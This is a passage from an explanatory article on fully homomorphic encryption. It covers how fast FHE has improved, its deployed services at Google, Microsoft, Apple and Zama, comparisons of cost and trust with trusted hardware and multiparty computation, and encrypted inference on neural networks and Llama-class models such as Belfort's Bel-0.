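The sevenfold yearly improvement claimed in the Real World Crypto abstract would compound to a factor of 4.7 trillion over the 15 years from 2011 to 2026. Dividing Gentry and Halevi's 30 minutes per refreshed bit by that factor gives 0.38 nanoseconds, about one clock cycle of the processor they used. If the claim held for that task, a server in 2026 could process encrypted bits about as fast as their machine processed unencrypted ones.

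Zama (2026) reports that TFHE bootstrapping, which refreshes a single bit, now takes less than one millisecond on a GPU. This is about 1.8 million times faster than the earlier 30 minutes, or an average of 2.6 times faster each year. Most of the improvement came early, when TFHE reached 13 milliseconds on a laptop. Since then, bootstrapping has become only about 1.3 times faster each year, including the gain from moving to a GPU.

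Progress in running AES under encryption followed a similar course. The wait for a result fell from 36 hours in 2012 to 4 minutes in 2015, an eightfold improvement each year. By the mid-2020s, TFHE programs could process a block in about 12 seconds on one thread. This further 20-fold speedup took roughly a decade, so the rate had slowed to about 1.35-fold a year.

The improvement is much larger when measured by throughput. The 2018 CKKS bootstrapping took 139.8 seconds for 128 numbers, or 1.1 seconds each. Choi and colleagues' 2025 GPU program took 12.8 milliseconds. If its ciphertext held the full 32,768 numbers, each took 0.4 microseconds, which is 2.8 million times faster than in 2018 and a more than eightfold improvement per year. The GPU program also had 128-bit security, up from 80-bit in 2018.

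But this calculation includes two gains that can't be repeated. Filling the ciphertext accounts for a factor of 256, though the 2018 program could have achieved some of that by using more slots. Moving from a CPU to a GPU accounts for perhaps another factor of 242, going by the program that *ARK* cites. The remaining factor of about 45, or 1.7-fold a year, came from better algorithms, better software and newer chips. The real progress was somewhat greater because the security level was also higher.

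From Gentry and Halevi to Choi and colleagues, the time per bit fell by a factor of about 90 billion, or between five- and sixfold a year, assuming that each CKKS number carries 20 bits. The comparison is loose, because a CKKS refresh returns approximate numbers and Gentry's returned exact bits. The claim of sevenfold yearly improvement is fairly close for large batches of approximate arithmetic, although the difference between 5.4-fold and sevenfold compounds to a factor of 50 over 15 years. The sevenfold figure is much too high for someone waiting for a single answer.

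The overhead has fallen by a smaller factor than encrypted computation has sped up, because unencrypted computation has also become cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the GPU computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in 15 years. An unchanged encrypted program would cost one sixty-fourth as much to run as in 2011, but so would its unencrypted counterpart, leaving the ratio between them the same. Dividing the 90-billion-fold gain by 64 would leave a reduction in overhead of about 1.4-billion-fold, or roughly fourfold a year.

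The calculation still favors FHE because it credits encrypted programs with the gain from moving from CPUs to GPUs, a move that ordinary neural networks also made, and earlier. Neural networks have also gained from chips that do arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because they tolerate rounding. FHE needs exact modular arithmetic with moduli of hundreds or thousands of bits. Splitting a modulus into shorter primes allows smaller arithmetic units but requires the server to perform more transforms.

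## Services in use since 2019 and the cheaper alternatives

The best-documented large services that compute on encrypted data each do one small, fixed job and don't bootstrap. One of the oldest, Google's, measures how many people who saw an online ad later bought something, and how much they spent in total. The company that showed the ad knows who saw it and the advertiser knows who bought something, but neither wants to share its list.

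*On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google protocol, by then in use for several years, that lets an ad company and a shop match their customers. Each side hashes every customer's identifier to a number and raises it to a secret power. Suppose an identifier hashes to 2, the arithmetic is modulo 23, and the secret exponents are 3 for the ad company and 5 for the shop. The ad company sends 2³ = 8, which the shop raises to the fifth power to get 16. The shop sends 2⁵ = 9, which the ad company cubes to get 16 as well. The two can therefore match customers by their doubly masked numbers. They shuffle the lists before sending them, so a match doesn't show who the customer is.

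With each masked identifier, the shop sends the amount that customer spent, encrypted with Paillier's additive scheme. The ad company adds up the encrypted amounts for the matches and returns the total, which only the shop can decrypt. Both sides learn how many customers matched.

On a typical day, each pair of companies ran the protocol about 1,000 times, with around 100,000 entries on each side. Each run used 74.4 seconds of processor time and 8 MB of traffic. At cloud prices that cost 0.084 cents, or 84 cents a day, and three-quarters of it paid for the network. An ordinary program could match two such lists in perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds, so the protocol still needed several thousand times as much computing. This overhead hardly mattered, because the plain computation costs almost nothing and nobody needs the reports immediately.

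Ion and colleagues also tried newer cryptography. Replacing Paillier's scheme with a lattice-based one cut the running time by about 40% but the cost by only 11%, and they concluded that the deployed protocol was still the best option for their setting. They valued simplicity highly because people at several companies have to understand, audit and maintain the system. Before Google released its Private Join and Compute software for such tasks in June 2019, its engineers had deliberately looked at what limited schemes could do. They asked, "Are those operations we can use?", as Google's Amanda Walker put it in Columbia University's *Google turns to retro cryptography to keep data sets private*, and concluded that they were.

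### Passwords and phone calls

Password Monitor, a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser, warns users if a saved password has appeared in a data breach. Ubergizmo (2021) reported its launch that January. According to Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor*, the browser obtains a keyed hash of the login through a protocol that hides the login from the server and the key from the browser. The browser then encrypts the hash, and the server checks it against a list of breached logins without decrypting it.

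In one of the two research papers behind the feature, the server tests an encrypted hash x against the listed hashes y₁, y₂ and so on by computing (x − y₁)(x − y₂)…, which is zero only if x is on the list. A product of 60,000 factors has depth 16, but the client can reduce the depth by also sending some encrypted powers of x. Microsoft built the service on its SEAL library, which doesn't implement bootstrapping.

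The browser also sends two bytes of a hash of the username in readable form, which divide the list into 65,536 groups. If the full list holds 4 billion logins, each check covers only about 60,000 of them. The two bytes reveal a little about the username but reduce the server's work to a tiny fraction. Google's Chrome offered a similar check in 2019 without this kind of encryption. According to Google's *Helping organizations do more without collecting more data* (2019), the check compared logins with over 4 billion unsafe ones by private set intersection, the family of matching protocols that includes the masking in the advertising example.

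*Apple’s Real World Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (2025), a Real World Crypto talk abstract, lists Photos, Safari, Mail and the Phone app among the places where Apple uses homomorphic encryption. In the Phone app, Live Caller ID Lookup looks up who is calling in a caller-identification company's database without revealing the number to the company. Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi (2024), in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, say that Live Caller ID Lookup uses BFV. They also mention the alternative of sending the whole database to the phone, but this works only for small databases that rarely change.

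Truecaller, a Swedish caller-identification company, had tried that alternative for years. Alnaqah (2025) explains in *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone* that the iPhone app could preload only a limited list of numbers, while the company's database covers billions. With the new feature, the phone works out which part of the database (a shard) would contain the caller's number, and which bucket within that shard. It sends the shard number unencrypted, with an encrypted list that has a 1 for the right bucket and a 0 for every other. The server uses this list as a selector, as in the table lookup described earlier, so only the requested bucket remains.

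The encryption hides the phone number being looked up, but not who is looking it up. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* describes two further layers of protection. Requests pass through two relays run by different parties, which removes the phone's internet address, and anonymous single-use tokens prove that the request comes from a registered user. Truecaller learns only that one of its users looked up a number in a particular shard.

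The phone sends two requests for every call, one to decide whether to block it and one to identify the caller. It does this even when it needs only one, because sending only that one would reveal something about the user. Alnaqah writes that response times below 100 milliseconds are realistic if the server keeps all its data in memory. Smaller shards would be faster but reveal more.

Truecaller launched the service in late January 2025 and had more than a million paying iPhone subscribers by May, according to its *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Its gross margin rose to 77.3% in the second quarter. This is weak evidence that encrypted lookups are affordable, because the accounts don't list the cost of the lookups separately and most Truecaller users are on Android.

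### One photo lookup, step by step

Enhanced Visual Search lets iPhone owners find photos by the name of a landmark. Apple's machine-learning research site describes the deployed feature, and Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), in *Wally*, give the design of the search protocol and its costs. A lookup works as follows:

1. A model on the phone finds a region of the photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images.
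2. Apple's server has grouped its landmark embeddings into clusters. The phone holds the centre of each cluster, and compares its own embedding with these to choose the nearest cluster.
3. The phone encrypts the embedding with BFV under a new key, and sends it with the cluster's number and new evaluation keys.
4. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address. The phone also sends fake queries, so the server can't tell which clusters the user is really interested in.
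5. The server multiplies the encrypted embedding by every embedding in that cluster. This gives an encrypted similarity score for each landmark, and the server returns the scores with the landmarks' names.
6. The phone decrypts the scores, weighs them with other clues such as location, and adds the best match to the photo's label.

The fifth step takes little computation because the server's own data is not encrypted. In tests by Asi and colleagues, multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted vector took 0.02 milliseconds, while multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.5 milliseconds, or 125 times as long. Computing all the scores needs only one level of multiplication, so a polynomial degree of 4,096 and an 83-bit modulus are enough, compared with 65,536 and 1,500 bits in the earlier CKKS example. An answer takes up 55 KB, which the server trims to 23.5 KB, compared with 24.6 MB for the ciphertext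 in that example.

Evaluation keys still make up most of what the phone sends. A server normally stores them once per user, but here that would let it recognise the same phone each time. The phone therefore has to send new keys with every query. To limit the amount of data sent, the design needs only two keys, which the server reuses for different rotations.

The fourth step saves the most work. If the cluster were completely hidden, the server would have to process the whole database for every query. Asi and colleagues compared their design with an estimate for Tiptoe, an earlier system that hides everything, on 3.2 million entries. At equal or slightly better accuracy, their design answered 29 times as many queries per second and used 1/31 of the traffic. These figures are scaled up from benchmarks on one machine to 10,000 processor cores, and they assume batches from 500,000 users, which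 keep the average number of fake queries below two per user.

The fake queries provide a weaker guarantee, differential privacy, which limits how much what the server sees can depend on one user. Apple set ε = 0.8 for the deployed feature, so anything the server observes is at most e⁰·⁸, or about 2.2, times as likely with a given user's queries as without them, apart from a one-in-a-million allowance. Asi and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for a single batch, and by the simplest accounting eight batches would also add up to 0.8. The guarantee fails if the relay and the server share what they know. The server could then link a user to clusters of landmarks, although the photo's embedding would stay encrypted.

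### Where bootstrapping is in production

Confidential blockchain transactions need fully homomorphic encryption. A public blockchain normally shows every balance and payment to everyone. Zama's protocol, which opened on Ethereum's main network at the end of 2025, keeps them encrypted with TFHE. To process a payment, the operators compare the encrypted amount with the encrypted balance, then subtract an encrypted value that equals the amount if the balance covers it and zero otherwise. An account's balance may change thousands of times over the years, so the depth of the computation isn't known in advance, and TFHE refreshes the ciphertexts as it goes. At launch, Zama put the capacity at about 20 transactions per second, a small load compared with Apple's or Microsoft's services, though each transaction can be worth a lot of money.

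In finance and health, companies and hospitals have mostly reported trials. Mastercard ran a proof of concept in a Singapore government programme, using FHE to share intelligence on financial crime between Singapore, the United States, India and Britain. In 2021 David Froelicher and colleagues repeated two published medical studies, one on cancer survival and one on genetics, using a version of CKKS in which several institutions hold parts of the key. The institutions refresh the ciphertexts together by exchanging messages, which is much less work than having a server refresh them alone.

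| Service | Scheme | Bootstraps | Published scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ad measurement | Paillier, with masked identifiers | no | about 1,000 runs a day per pair of companies | in production by 2020 |
| Edge Password Monitor | levelled, SEAL library | no | 4 billion logins, about 60,000 per check | product since 2021 |
| Live Caller ID Lookup | BFV | no | Truecaller has over a million paying iPhone subscribers | product since iOS 18 |
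| Enhanced Visual Search | BFV | no | no usage figures | product since iOS 18 |
| Zama's protocol | TFHE | yes | about 20 transactions a second at launch | product since late 2025 |
| Mastercard's financial-crime test | FHE | not stated | four countries | proof of concept |
| Medical studies by Froelicher and colleagues | multiparty CKKS | yes, jointly | two studies | research |

Four of the five products in the table, including all those from the biggest companies, fit the hypothesis that large deployments use partial or levelled schemes on small, fixed tasks. The table doesn't cover every deployment, and banks and governments may run more ambitious systems that they don't describe in public. But the pattern also has a technical explanation, since a task with a known, shallow depth avoids bootstrapping, the most computationally intensive operation.

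### When the guarantee is worth the price

Suppose a computation costs c unencrypted and k times as much under encryption. A buyer should accept the encrypted version if the guarantee is worth more than the extra cost, (k − 1)c. With k = 4,000, the slowdown Kun measured for a fraud detector, encryption adds about $0.004 to a lookup that normally costs a millionth of a dollar, which many buyers could afford, and about $4,000 to a job that normally costs one dollar.

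Whether FHE is practical therefore depends on the cost of the unencrypted computation as well as the overhead. Google's ad measurement also had an overhead in the thousands, but it cost less than a dollar a day. A faster scheme could save thousands of dollars on the job that costs one dollar unencrypted, but it would save Google almost nothing.

Apple's lookups can cost even less than the model's example. At the throughput that Asi and colleagues report, a query takes about 0.4 seconds on one core, including fake queries. That computation costs about a ten-thousandth of a cent at the price of one cent per core-hour in the study by Ion and colleagues. The 0.56 MB of traffic would cost up to 0.0045 cents, over 40 times as much. A billion lookups would cost about $46,000, nearly all of it for the network. The actual cost depends on Apple's own prices and databases, but faster arithmetic would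 barely reduce it for this kind of task.

Moreno Sarriés's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What are the financial costs associated with the use of Homomorphic Encryption*, estimated the total annual cost of encrypted data analysis in Amazon's cloud at $125,558. Expert staff accounted for over 98% of that, so free computing would have saved at most about $2,500.

This result depends on the size of the workload. A staff cost of $123,000 adds 12 cents to each lookup at a million lookups a year, but only about 0.01 cents at a billion. If the extra computing cost is $0.004 per lookup, computing costs more than staff above about 31 million lookups a year. Large technology companies are well above that number and can share one team of cryptographers among many features. A hospital with a few thousand records to analyse is far below it and may benefit more from an easier compiler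 than from a faster chip. The thesis is based on published benchmarks and salary data for particular workloads, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to other projects.

### Trusting a chip, a partner or a contract

The buyer will also compare FHE with other ways of protecting the data. If a cheaper method gives most of the protection, the extra cost of FHE buys only the difference between the two guarantees, which may be small.

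The main competitor to fully homomorphic encryption is the trusted execution environment. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, where the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement of which program it is running, which a user can check before sending data. Because the program works on decrypted data, it runs at nearly full speed. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. At that rate, a job that costs one dollar without protection would cost at most $1.07, compared with $4,000 under fully homomorphic encryption.

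Apple's choices are a useful test of the break-even model because the company makes similar promises about both methods. It uses BFV to look up a landmark or a phone number. For AI requests that are too demanding for the phone, it built Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, where requests are readable on Apple's servers during processing. Apple designed the chips, publishes the server software for outsiders to inspect, and programs its phones to send data only to servers running that software. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Both companies employ experts in homomorphic encryption but chose to rely on hardware for these more demanding requests.

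Google made the same choice for some advertising reports. It designed its Aggregation Service, which combines encrypted reports from many users' devices, to run only in a trusted execution environment in its own cloud or Amazon's. But Ion and colleagues had listed such isolated hardware among the alternatives that the companies in their setting might find less acceptable. Two businesses that each guard their own customer list may need more convincing than a browser user who never sees the arrangement.

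In October 2025 several research teams showed that users of such hardware have to trust anyone with physical access to it. One attack, Battering RAM, used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. Another, TEE.fail, recorded the traffic to DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It extracted the keys Intel processors use to sign proof that a program is running under protection, which lets an attacker forge that proof. On AMD processors, it recovered secret keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. It also affected Nvidia's protection for GPUs, because that relies on a protected processor next to the GPU.

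TEE.fail worked because the memory encryption is deterministic, like textbook RSA, so an observer can recognise repeated values at the same address. Randomised encryption would prevent this but needs extra memory and time. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products stop attacks with physical access. The need for physical access reduces the danger from outside hackers, but a cloud company owns the machines and can open them. FHE protects data from that company whatever it does to the hardware.

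Secure multiparty computation replaces trust in a chip with trust that two organisations won't conspire. In the simplest form, each user splits a number into random shares. Working modulo 100, one user splits 5 into 62 and 43, and another splits 3 into 18 and 85. The first server adds 62 and 18 to get 80, and the second adds 43 and 85 to get 28. Neither server learns anything about the inputs, but their results add up to 8 modulo 100, which is the sum of the original numbers. The servers only perform ordinary additions, so the overhead is slight.

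Apple and Google's system for warning people of exposure to COVID-19 used this method to produce statistics for health authorities, with two separate organisations running the servers. Divvi Up's *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* calls the system one of the largest deployments of secure multiparty computation. More general protocols cost more. For Google's ad measurement, the best method that could have computed any function of the matches cost about 1.7 cents per run, 20 times as much as the specialised one.

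Asi and colleagues consider the need for two independent, capable and trusted organisations a significant barrier to private search. Their own design still needs a relay that doesn't collude with the server, but a relay only forwards messages, so one is easier to find.

Under a contract, one company hands over its data, and the other promises to use it only as agreed and to delete it afterwards. This requires no cryptography and adds no computation. The loan company of 1978 could have relied on such a promise from its time-sharing service. But a contract does not protect the data if an employee steals it or a hacker breaks in. Ion and colleagues point out that the messages in their protocol would reveal nothing beyond the agreed result even if someone stole the logs.

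| Method | Extra computing cost | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| FHE | often thousands of times the plain cost | the mathematical assumption, the software on the user's device |
| Trusted execution environment | a few per cent for large models on an H100 | the chip maker, and everyone with physical access |
| Secure multiparty computation | slight for sums, much more for general programs | that the organisations don't collude |
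| Contract | none | the other company's honesty, staff and security |
| Processing on the user's device | none on the server | the device, which must hold the program and data |

The security of FHE became slightly less certain in November 2026 because of Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices, which BFV, CKKS and TFHE all rely on as deployed. The attack is still impractical. Goldwasser, whose own company sells homomorphic encryption, describes cryptography combined with secure hardware as the most powerful tool for protecting digital life. The methods in the table combine well. For example, a server could run FHE inside protected hardware, so that an attacker would have to defeat both to read the data.

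### Reasons other than cost

Computing cost can't be the whole reason FHE is used so narrowly, because much cheaper cryptographic methods are also uncommon. Ion and colleagues could run their protocol for 84 cents a day, but wrote that routine use of secure computation between businesses remained rare. Few business problems meet all the conditions that they thought had made their own case succeed: the result was of central importance to advertisers, both sides badly wanted to keep their data private, the alternatives were risky, the problem had an efficient solution, and the result wasn't needed quickly.

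Weak demand is therefore a serious rival explanation. Most companies already send readable data to cloud providers under contract, and a stronger guarantee brings in revenue only if customers notice it and care. For caller identification, the demand came from Apple. A company that wants to offer the live feature on iPhones has to run a server for encrypted lookups, so Truecaller took on the extra computing to reach iPhone customers. Apple has since opened the same system to developers who want to filter web addresses, according to its *Verify identity and establish trust*. If this spreads, it will be because a platform owner required it and supplied the software, not because thousands of companies each applied the break-even model.

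Users may not value the privacy guarantee even when they get it free. In December 2024 the developer Jeff Johnson complained that Apple had switched on Enhanced Visual Search without asking. He objected to the phone sending out any information derived from private photos, and a mathematical argument that few people can check did not satisfy him.

The Delft thesis suggests that lack of expertise matters most for smaller organisations. This problem is hard to separate from cost, because scarce experts are expensive and much of their work is making slow programs fast enough. If FHE had no overhead, a programmer could ignore packing, noise and depth, and would need far less help.

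Cautious buyers are waiting for official standards. A community group agreed on security parameters after a first meeting in 2017, but NIST was still collecting proposals in October 2026. It expects its current call for submissions to clarify the later steps towards recommendations or a standard, so a finished standard is probably years away. Microsoft and Apple, which have their own cryptographers to judge the risk, went ahead without one, but a bank or ministry that may only buy certified products can't.

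The last obstacle is that encryption doesn't prove that the server ran the right program. NIST mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy. The server supplies a short proof that it computed the result correctly, but producing the proof adds a great deal of work to the encrypted computation. In Zama's protocol, several operators repeat each computation and compare the results. They can do this because the ciphertexts and the program are public.

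Proof that the server had done the computation correctly would add little to the lookup services. Truecaller's users already rely on Truecaller to keep its database accurate, and if an entry is wrong, proof that the server searched it correctly wouldn't help them. Such a proof would matter more to a hospital that sends its own scans to a cloud company. Without it, the hospital would know that nobody had read the scans, but not whether the company had used the diagnostic model it was paid to use, and a wrong diagnosis could do more harm than a leak.

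## Encrypted machine learning from 2016 to 2026

Running a diagnostic model takes much more computation than looking up a phone number. The model would probably be a neural network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function, called the activation, to each sum. Between 2016 and 2026, the networks that researchers ran on encrypted data grew from about 86,000 weights to 8 billion.

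### Handwritten digits and squared activations

*CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that identified encrypted images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set, with 99% accuracy.

The network computes 845 weighted sums over small patches of a 28-by-28-pixel image and squares each one. It combines the squares into 100 new sums, squares those, and computes ten scores from them, one for each digit. The client decrypts the scores and picks the highest. The server knows the weights, so the only products of two encrypted values are the 945 squares. No path through the network contains more than two squarings, so a levelled scheme is enough.

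Ordinary networks use activations such as ReLU or the sigmoid, which a server can't compute exactly with only additions and multiplications. Without activations, the whole network would be no more powerful than a single layer, because combining weighted sums only gives another weighted sum. Squaring is the simplest function that avoids this, and it takes only one multiplication. But the designers had to train the network with squares from the start, and squares are unsuitable for deep networks because repeated squaring can make values enormous. For example, squaring 3 ten times in a row gives a number with 489 digits.

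CryptoNets made about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC by putting the pixel at the same position in 4,096 images into the slots of one ciphertext. A full batch took about 250 seconds, and a single image took just as long.

Later programs improved either throughput or latency. A GPU version classified 10,000 digits in 14.1 seconds, or 1.4 milliseconds each. Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach cut latency by more than a factor of ten in *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2018) by changing how the ciphertexts represent the data. An interactive protocol from the same year took only 30 milliseconds, but the client had to help compute the activations.

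Classifying photographs requires deeper networks. In 2022 Eunsang Lee and colleagues ran ResNet-20 under CKKS on small colour photos from CIFAR-10, a test set with ten categories. They replaced ReLU with polynomial approximations and bootstrapped between layers. One photo took about 38 minutes on a single processor thread. The Belgian company Belfort later demonstrated the same network on a GPU in under 200 milliseconds, more than 11,000 times faster. If the GPU accounts for a factor of 600, as it did for Kun's recommender, better algorithms and software account for the remaining factor of about 19.

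### What makes a transformer harder

Modern language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. Most of the recent encrypted tests use Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers that represents each token as 4,096 numbers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It multiplies a token's query by the earlier tokens' keys to get scores, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values.

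The server knows the model's weights, but the queries, keys and values all depend on the user's encrypted text. Attention therefore multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. In tests by Asi and colleagues, this took 125 times as long as multiplying an encrypted number by a known one.

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues note in *PowerSoftmax* (2024) that neither softmax nor the normalisation step is a polynomial. The server can approximate them with high-degree polynomials, which is slow, or the designer can replace them with something simpler before training, which rules out using an existing model unchanged.

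The server can keep the degree down by shrinking the scores first. Halving them to 1, 0.5 and 0 gives softmax weights of 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186. Squaring these and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 again. The server can therefore approximate the exponential over a narrow range, then square and rescale as often as needed. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method. Each rescaling needs its own approximation, because CKKS can't divide by an encrypted number.

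Normalisation keeps the numbers in a similar range from layer to layer. Llama divides each list by its root mean square, so (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13). This requires an inverse square root, which the server also has to approximate.

All these approximations are harder over a wider range of inputs. By a standard bound that Fan and colleagues cite, the polynomial degree that suffices for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width of the range. Language models produce a few values far larger than the rest, and since every slot goes through the same polynomial, a single outlier can increase the work for thousands of ordinary values.

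In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced the outliers without retraining the model. They applied a rotation, which spreads a large value over many positions without changing the vector's length. For example, a rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5). Much of the rotation can be built into the unencrypted weights beforehand, so that part adds no work to the encrypted computation. They also put fixed tokens in front of the text, because the largest values tend to arise at the start.

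After the last layer, the model has a score for each of its 128,256 possible tokens, and the server has to choose one. Finding the highest score under encryption takes a knockout tournament of 17 rounds. If the top two scores are nearly equal, an approximate comparison can return a blend of the two tokens that corresponds to neither. The server then has to look up the chosen token's list of numbers while the choice is still encrypted. The client could instead decrypt the scores and choose the token, but it would have to stay online and send a new ciphertext for every token.

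Generating each new token also requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which models store in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3 8B, the cache grows by 65,536 numbers per token, or about 67 MB for 513 tokens at 16 bits per number. Encrypted with the 1,500-bit modulus of the earlier CKKS example, the same cache would take 25 GB. A 60-bit modulus would reduce it to about 1 GB but leave the ciphertexts almost no room for multiplications.

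### The first encrypted transformers

Zama's *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* showed how to run parts of a language model on encrypted data. *EncryptedLLM* reported a complete pass through GPT-2, a 2019 model, with a GPU speed-up of more than 200 times. Research then moved to models of about 8 billion weights. Park and colleagues list running times for several earlier systems, including NEXUS, MOAI, THOR and a multi-GPU program by Jayashankar and colleagues. THOR ran BERT-base, an older and much smaller model. In *Cachemir*, Yu (2026) designed a way to pack ciphertexts around the KV cache.

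| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 tokens | one A100 | 602 s |
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens | four A100s | 52 s per input token |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens | one A100 | 225 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | eight H100s | 295 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | eight B200s | 134 s |
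| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | last 128 of 4,096 tokens | eight RTX 4090s | 85 s, then 33 s per output token |
| Yu | Llama-3-8B | – | GPU | under 100 s per output token |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | one H100 | 366 s |

Jayashankar and colleagues' system would have given users an answer sooner than Fan and colleagues' system, but it ranks lower when the number of GPUs is taken into account. It used 2,360 GPU-seconds on H100s to process 128 tokens, over six times as many as Fan and colleagues' system.

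The model's weights need no encryption, but the server has to encode them as polynomials before it can multiply ciphertexts by them. With a 1,500-bit modulus, 8 billion encoded weights would fill about 3 terabytes, and an H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so the server has to encode weights during the computation. This encoding was the main bottleneck in the linear steps of an earlier design. Fan and colleagues reused each encoded piece for several ciphertexts, which, along with other changes to the layout, cut the total time from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

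Park and colleagues handled much longer inputs by encrypting only the last 128 tokens. This works when a confidential question follows a long public document, but not when the document itself is confidential. They estimated the running time by timing one layer and multiplying by 32, and they did not include the choice of the next token.

### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, an encrypted version of Llama 3.1 8B that anyone can try online. It runs on eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. According to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026), a news report based on Belfort's figures, Bel-0 uses CKKS at 128-bit security and runs all 32 layers with the model's original weights. It also chooses each token under encryption, so the client only sends the prompt and decrypts the answer.

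Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds to produce the first token, then generates 1.7 tokens per second. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 134 seconds to process 128 tokens on the same number of B200s, so Bel-0 is up to 28 times faster at processing the prompt, depending on the length of Belfort's test prompt. Faisal reports 0.083 tokens per second for Sylph, the fastest academic prototype, so Bel-0 generates text about 20 times faster. The same model without encryption is roughly 70 times faster than Bel-0.

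Encryption barely affects the quality of the answers. In a test of 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model about 85 times (0.028%).

Belfort calls Bel-0 the first language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Whether it was first depends on the definition, because over a year earlier Cornami (2025) announced that it and the startup DESILO had deployed a language model based on FHE. Bel-0 is easier to assess than that model, since the public can use it and Belfort has published details of its limits.

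Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a maximum of 128 tokens for the prompt and 513 for the whole request, including the answer. The system serves one request at a time and can't take follow-up questions. Belfort recommends it for jobs such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight. At the measured speed, it could give about 3,500 ten-token answers in ten hours, but each document and its instructions would have to fit into 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words.

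The preview does not yet keep its users' data private. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can decrypt it. On the home page, Belfort invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" but also warns them not to submit real sensitive data.

The shared key is a choice for the preview, and testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys. Each secret key needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys, which take about an hour to generate. The user has to upload them once, which would take another hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, a request with a 100-token answer sends only about 1.4 MB in total.

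Even with separate keys, the server would learn the time, size and network address of each user's request. As with FHE in general, the user gets no proof that the server ran the right model, though Belfort points out that ordinary cloud AI services don't offer such proofs either.

### The price of an encrypted token

Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar, or $357 per million tokens, if several users shared one B200. Faisal reports 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the same model hosted without encryption, or about $0.18 per million, so encryption makes the model 2,000 times as expensive. (The article also gives a figure of "more than 600 times", which doesn't follow from its other figures.) Hosting the model in a trusted execution environment instead would add perhaps a cent to the $0.18.

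Encryption multiplies the price by far more than the 70-fold slowdown. An unencrypted model that answers one user at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, and commercial services lower the price of each request by using that capacity to answer other users.

The $357 is also an estimate for a service that does not exist yet. The price at Bel-0's measured speed depends on the hourly cost of a B200 GPU. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI hardware, reports speeds and costs for an unencrypted Llama model with 70 billion weights that imply about $1.70 per hour. At that rate, eight GPUs cost $13.60 an hour and produce 6,120 encrypted tokens in that time, or about $2,200 per million tokens. Customers who rent GPUs by the hour may pay more, and each extra dollar per GPU-hour adds about $1,300 to the price per million.

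| Model and basis | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Bel-0 at measured speed, $1.70 per GPU-hour | about $2,200 |
| Bel-0 at measured speed, $4 per GPU-hour | about $5,200 |
| Bel-0, Belfort's estimate for a shared GPU | $357 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unencrypted and hosted | about $0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unencrypted on B200s | $0.08 to $0.20 |

At $1.70 per hour, Belfort's estimate requires each GPU to produce about six times as many tokens as in the preview. Sharing may achieve this for colleagues who use one company key. Sharing is harder for strangers, because a server can't pack data under different keys into one ciphertext, and four sets of evaluation keys take up 180 GB, about all the memory of a B200.

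The figures for the 70-billion-weight model suggest that a factor of 2,000 understates the extra computing. That model costs about as much per token on B200s as the hosted 8-billion-weight model, although it does nearly nine times as much arithmetic. If cost is proportional to arithmetic, the smaller model should cost 1 or 2 cents per million tokens on B200s. Bel-0 would then cost between 15,000 and 40,000 times as much, even by Belfort's estimate.

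The price may not matter for a single valuable answer. The longest answer Bel-0 can give to a 128-token prompt is 385 tokens. It would cost 14 cents by Belfort's estimate, or 85 cents at the measured speed, and take almost four minutes.

### Cheaper than in-house by 2029?

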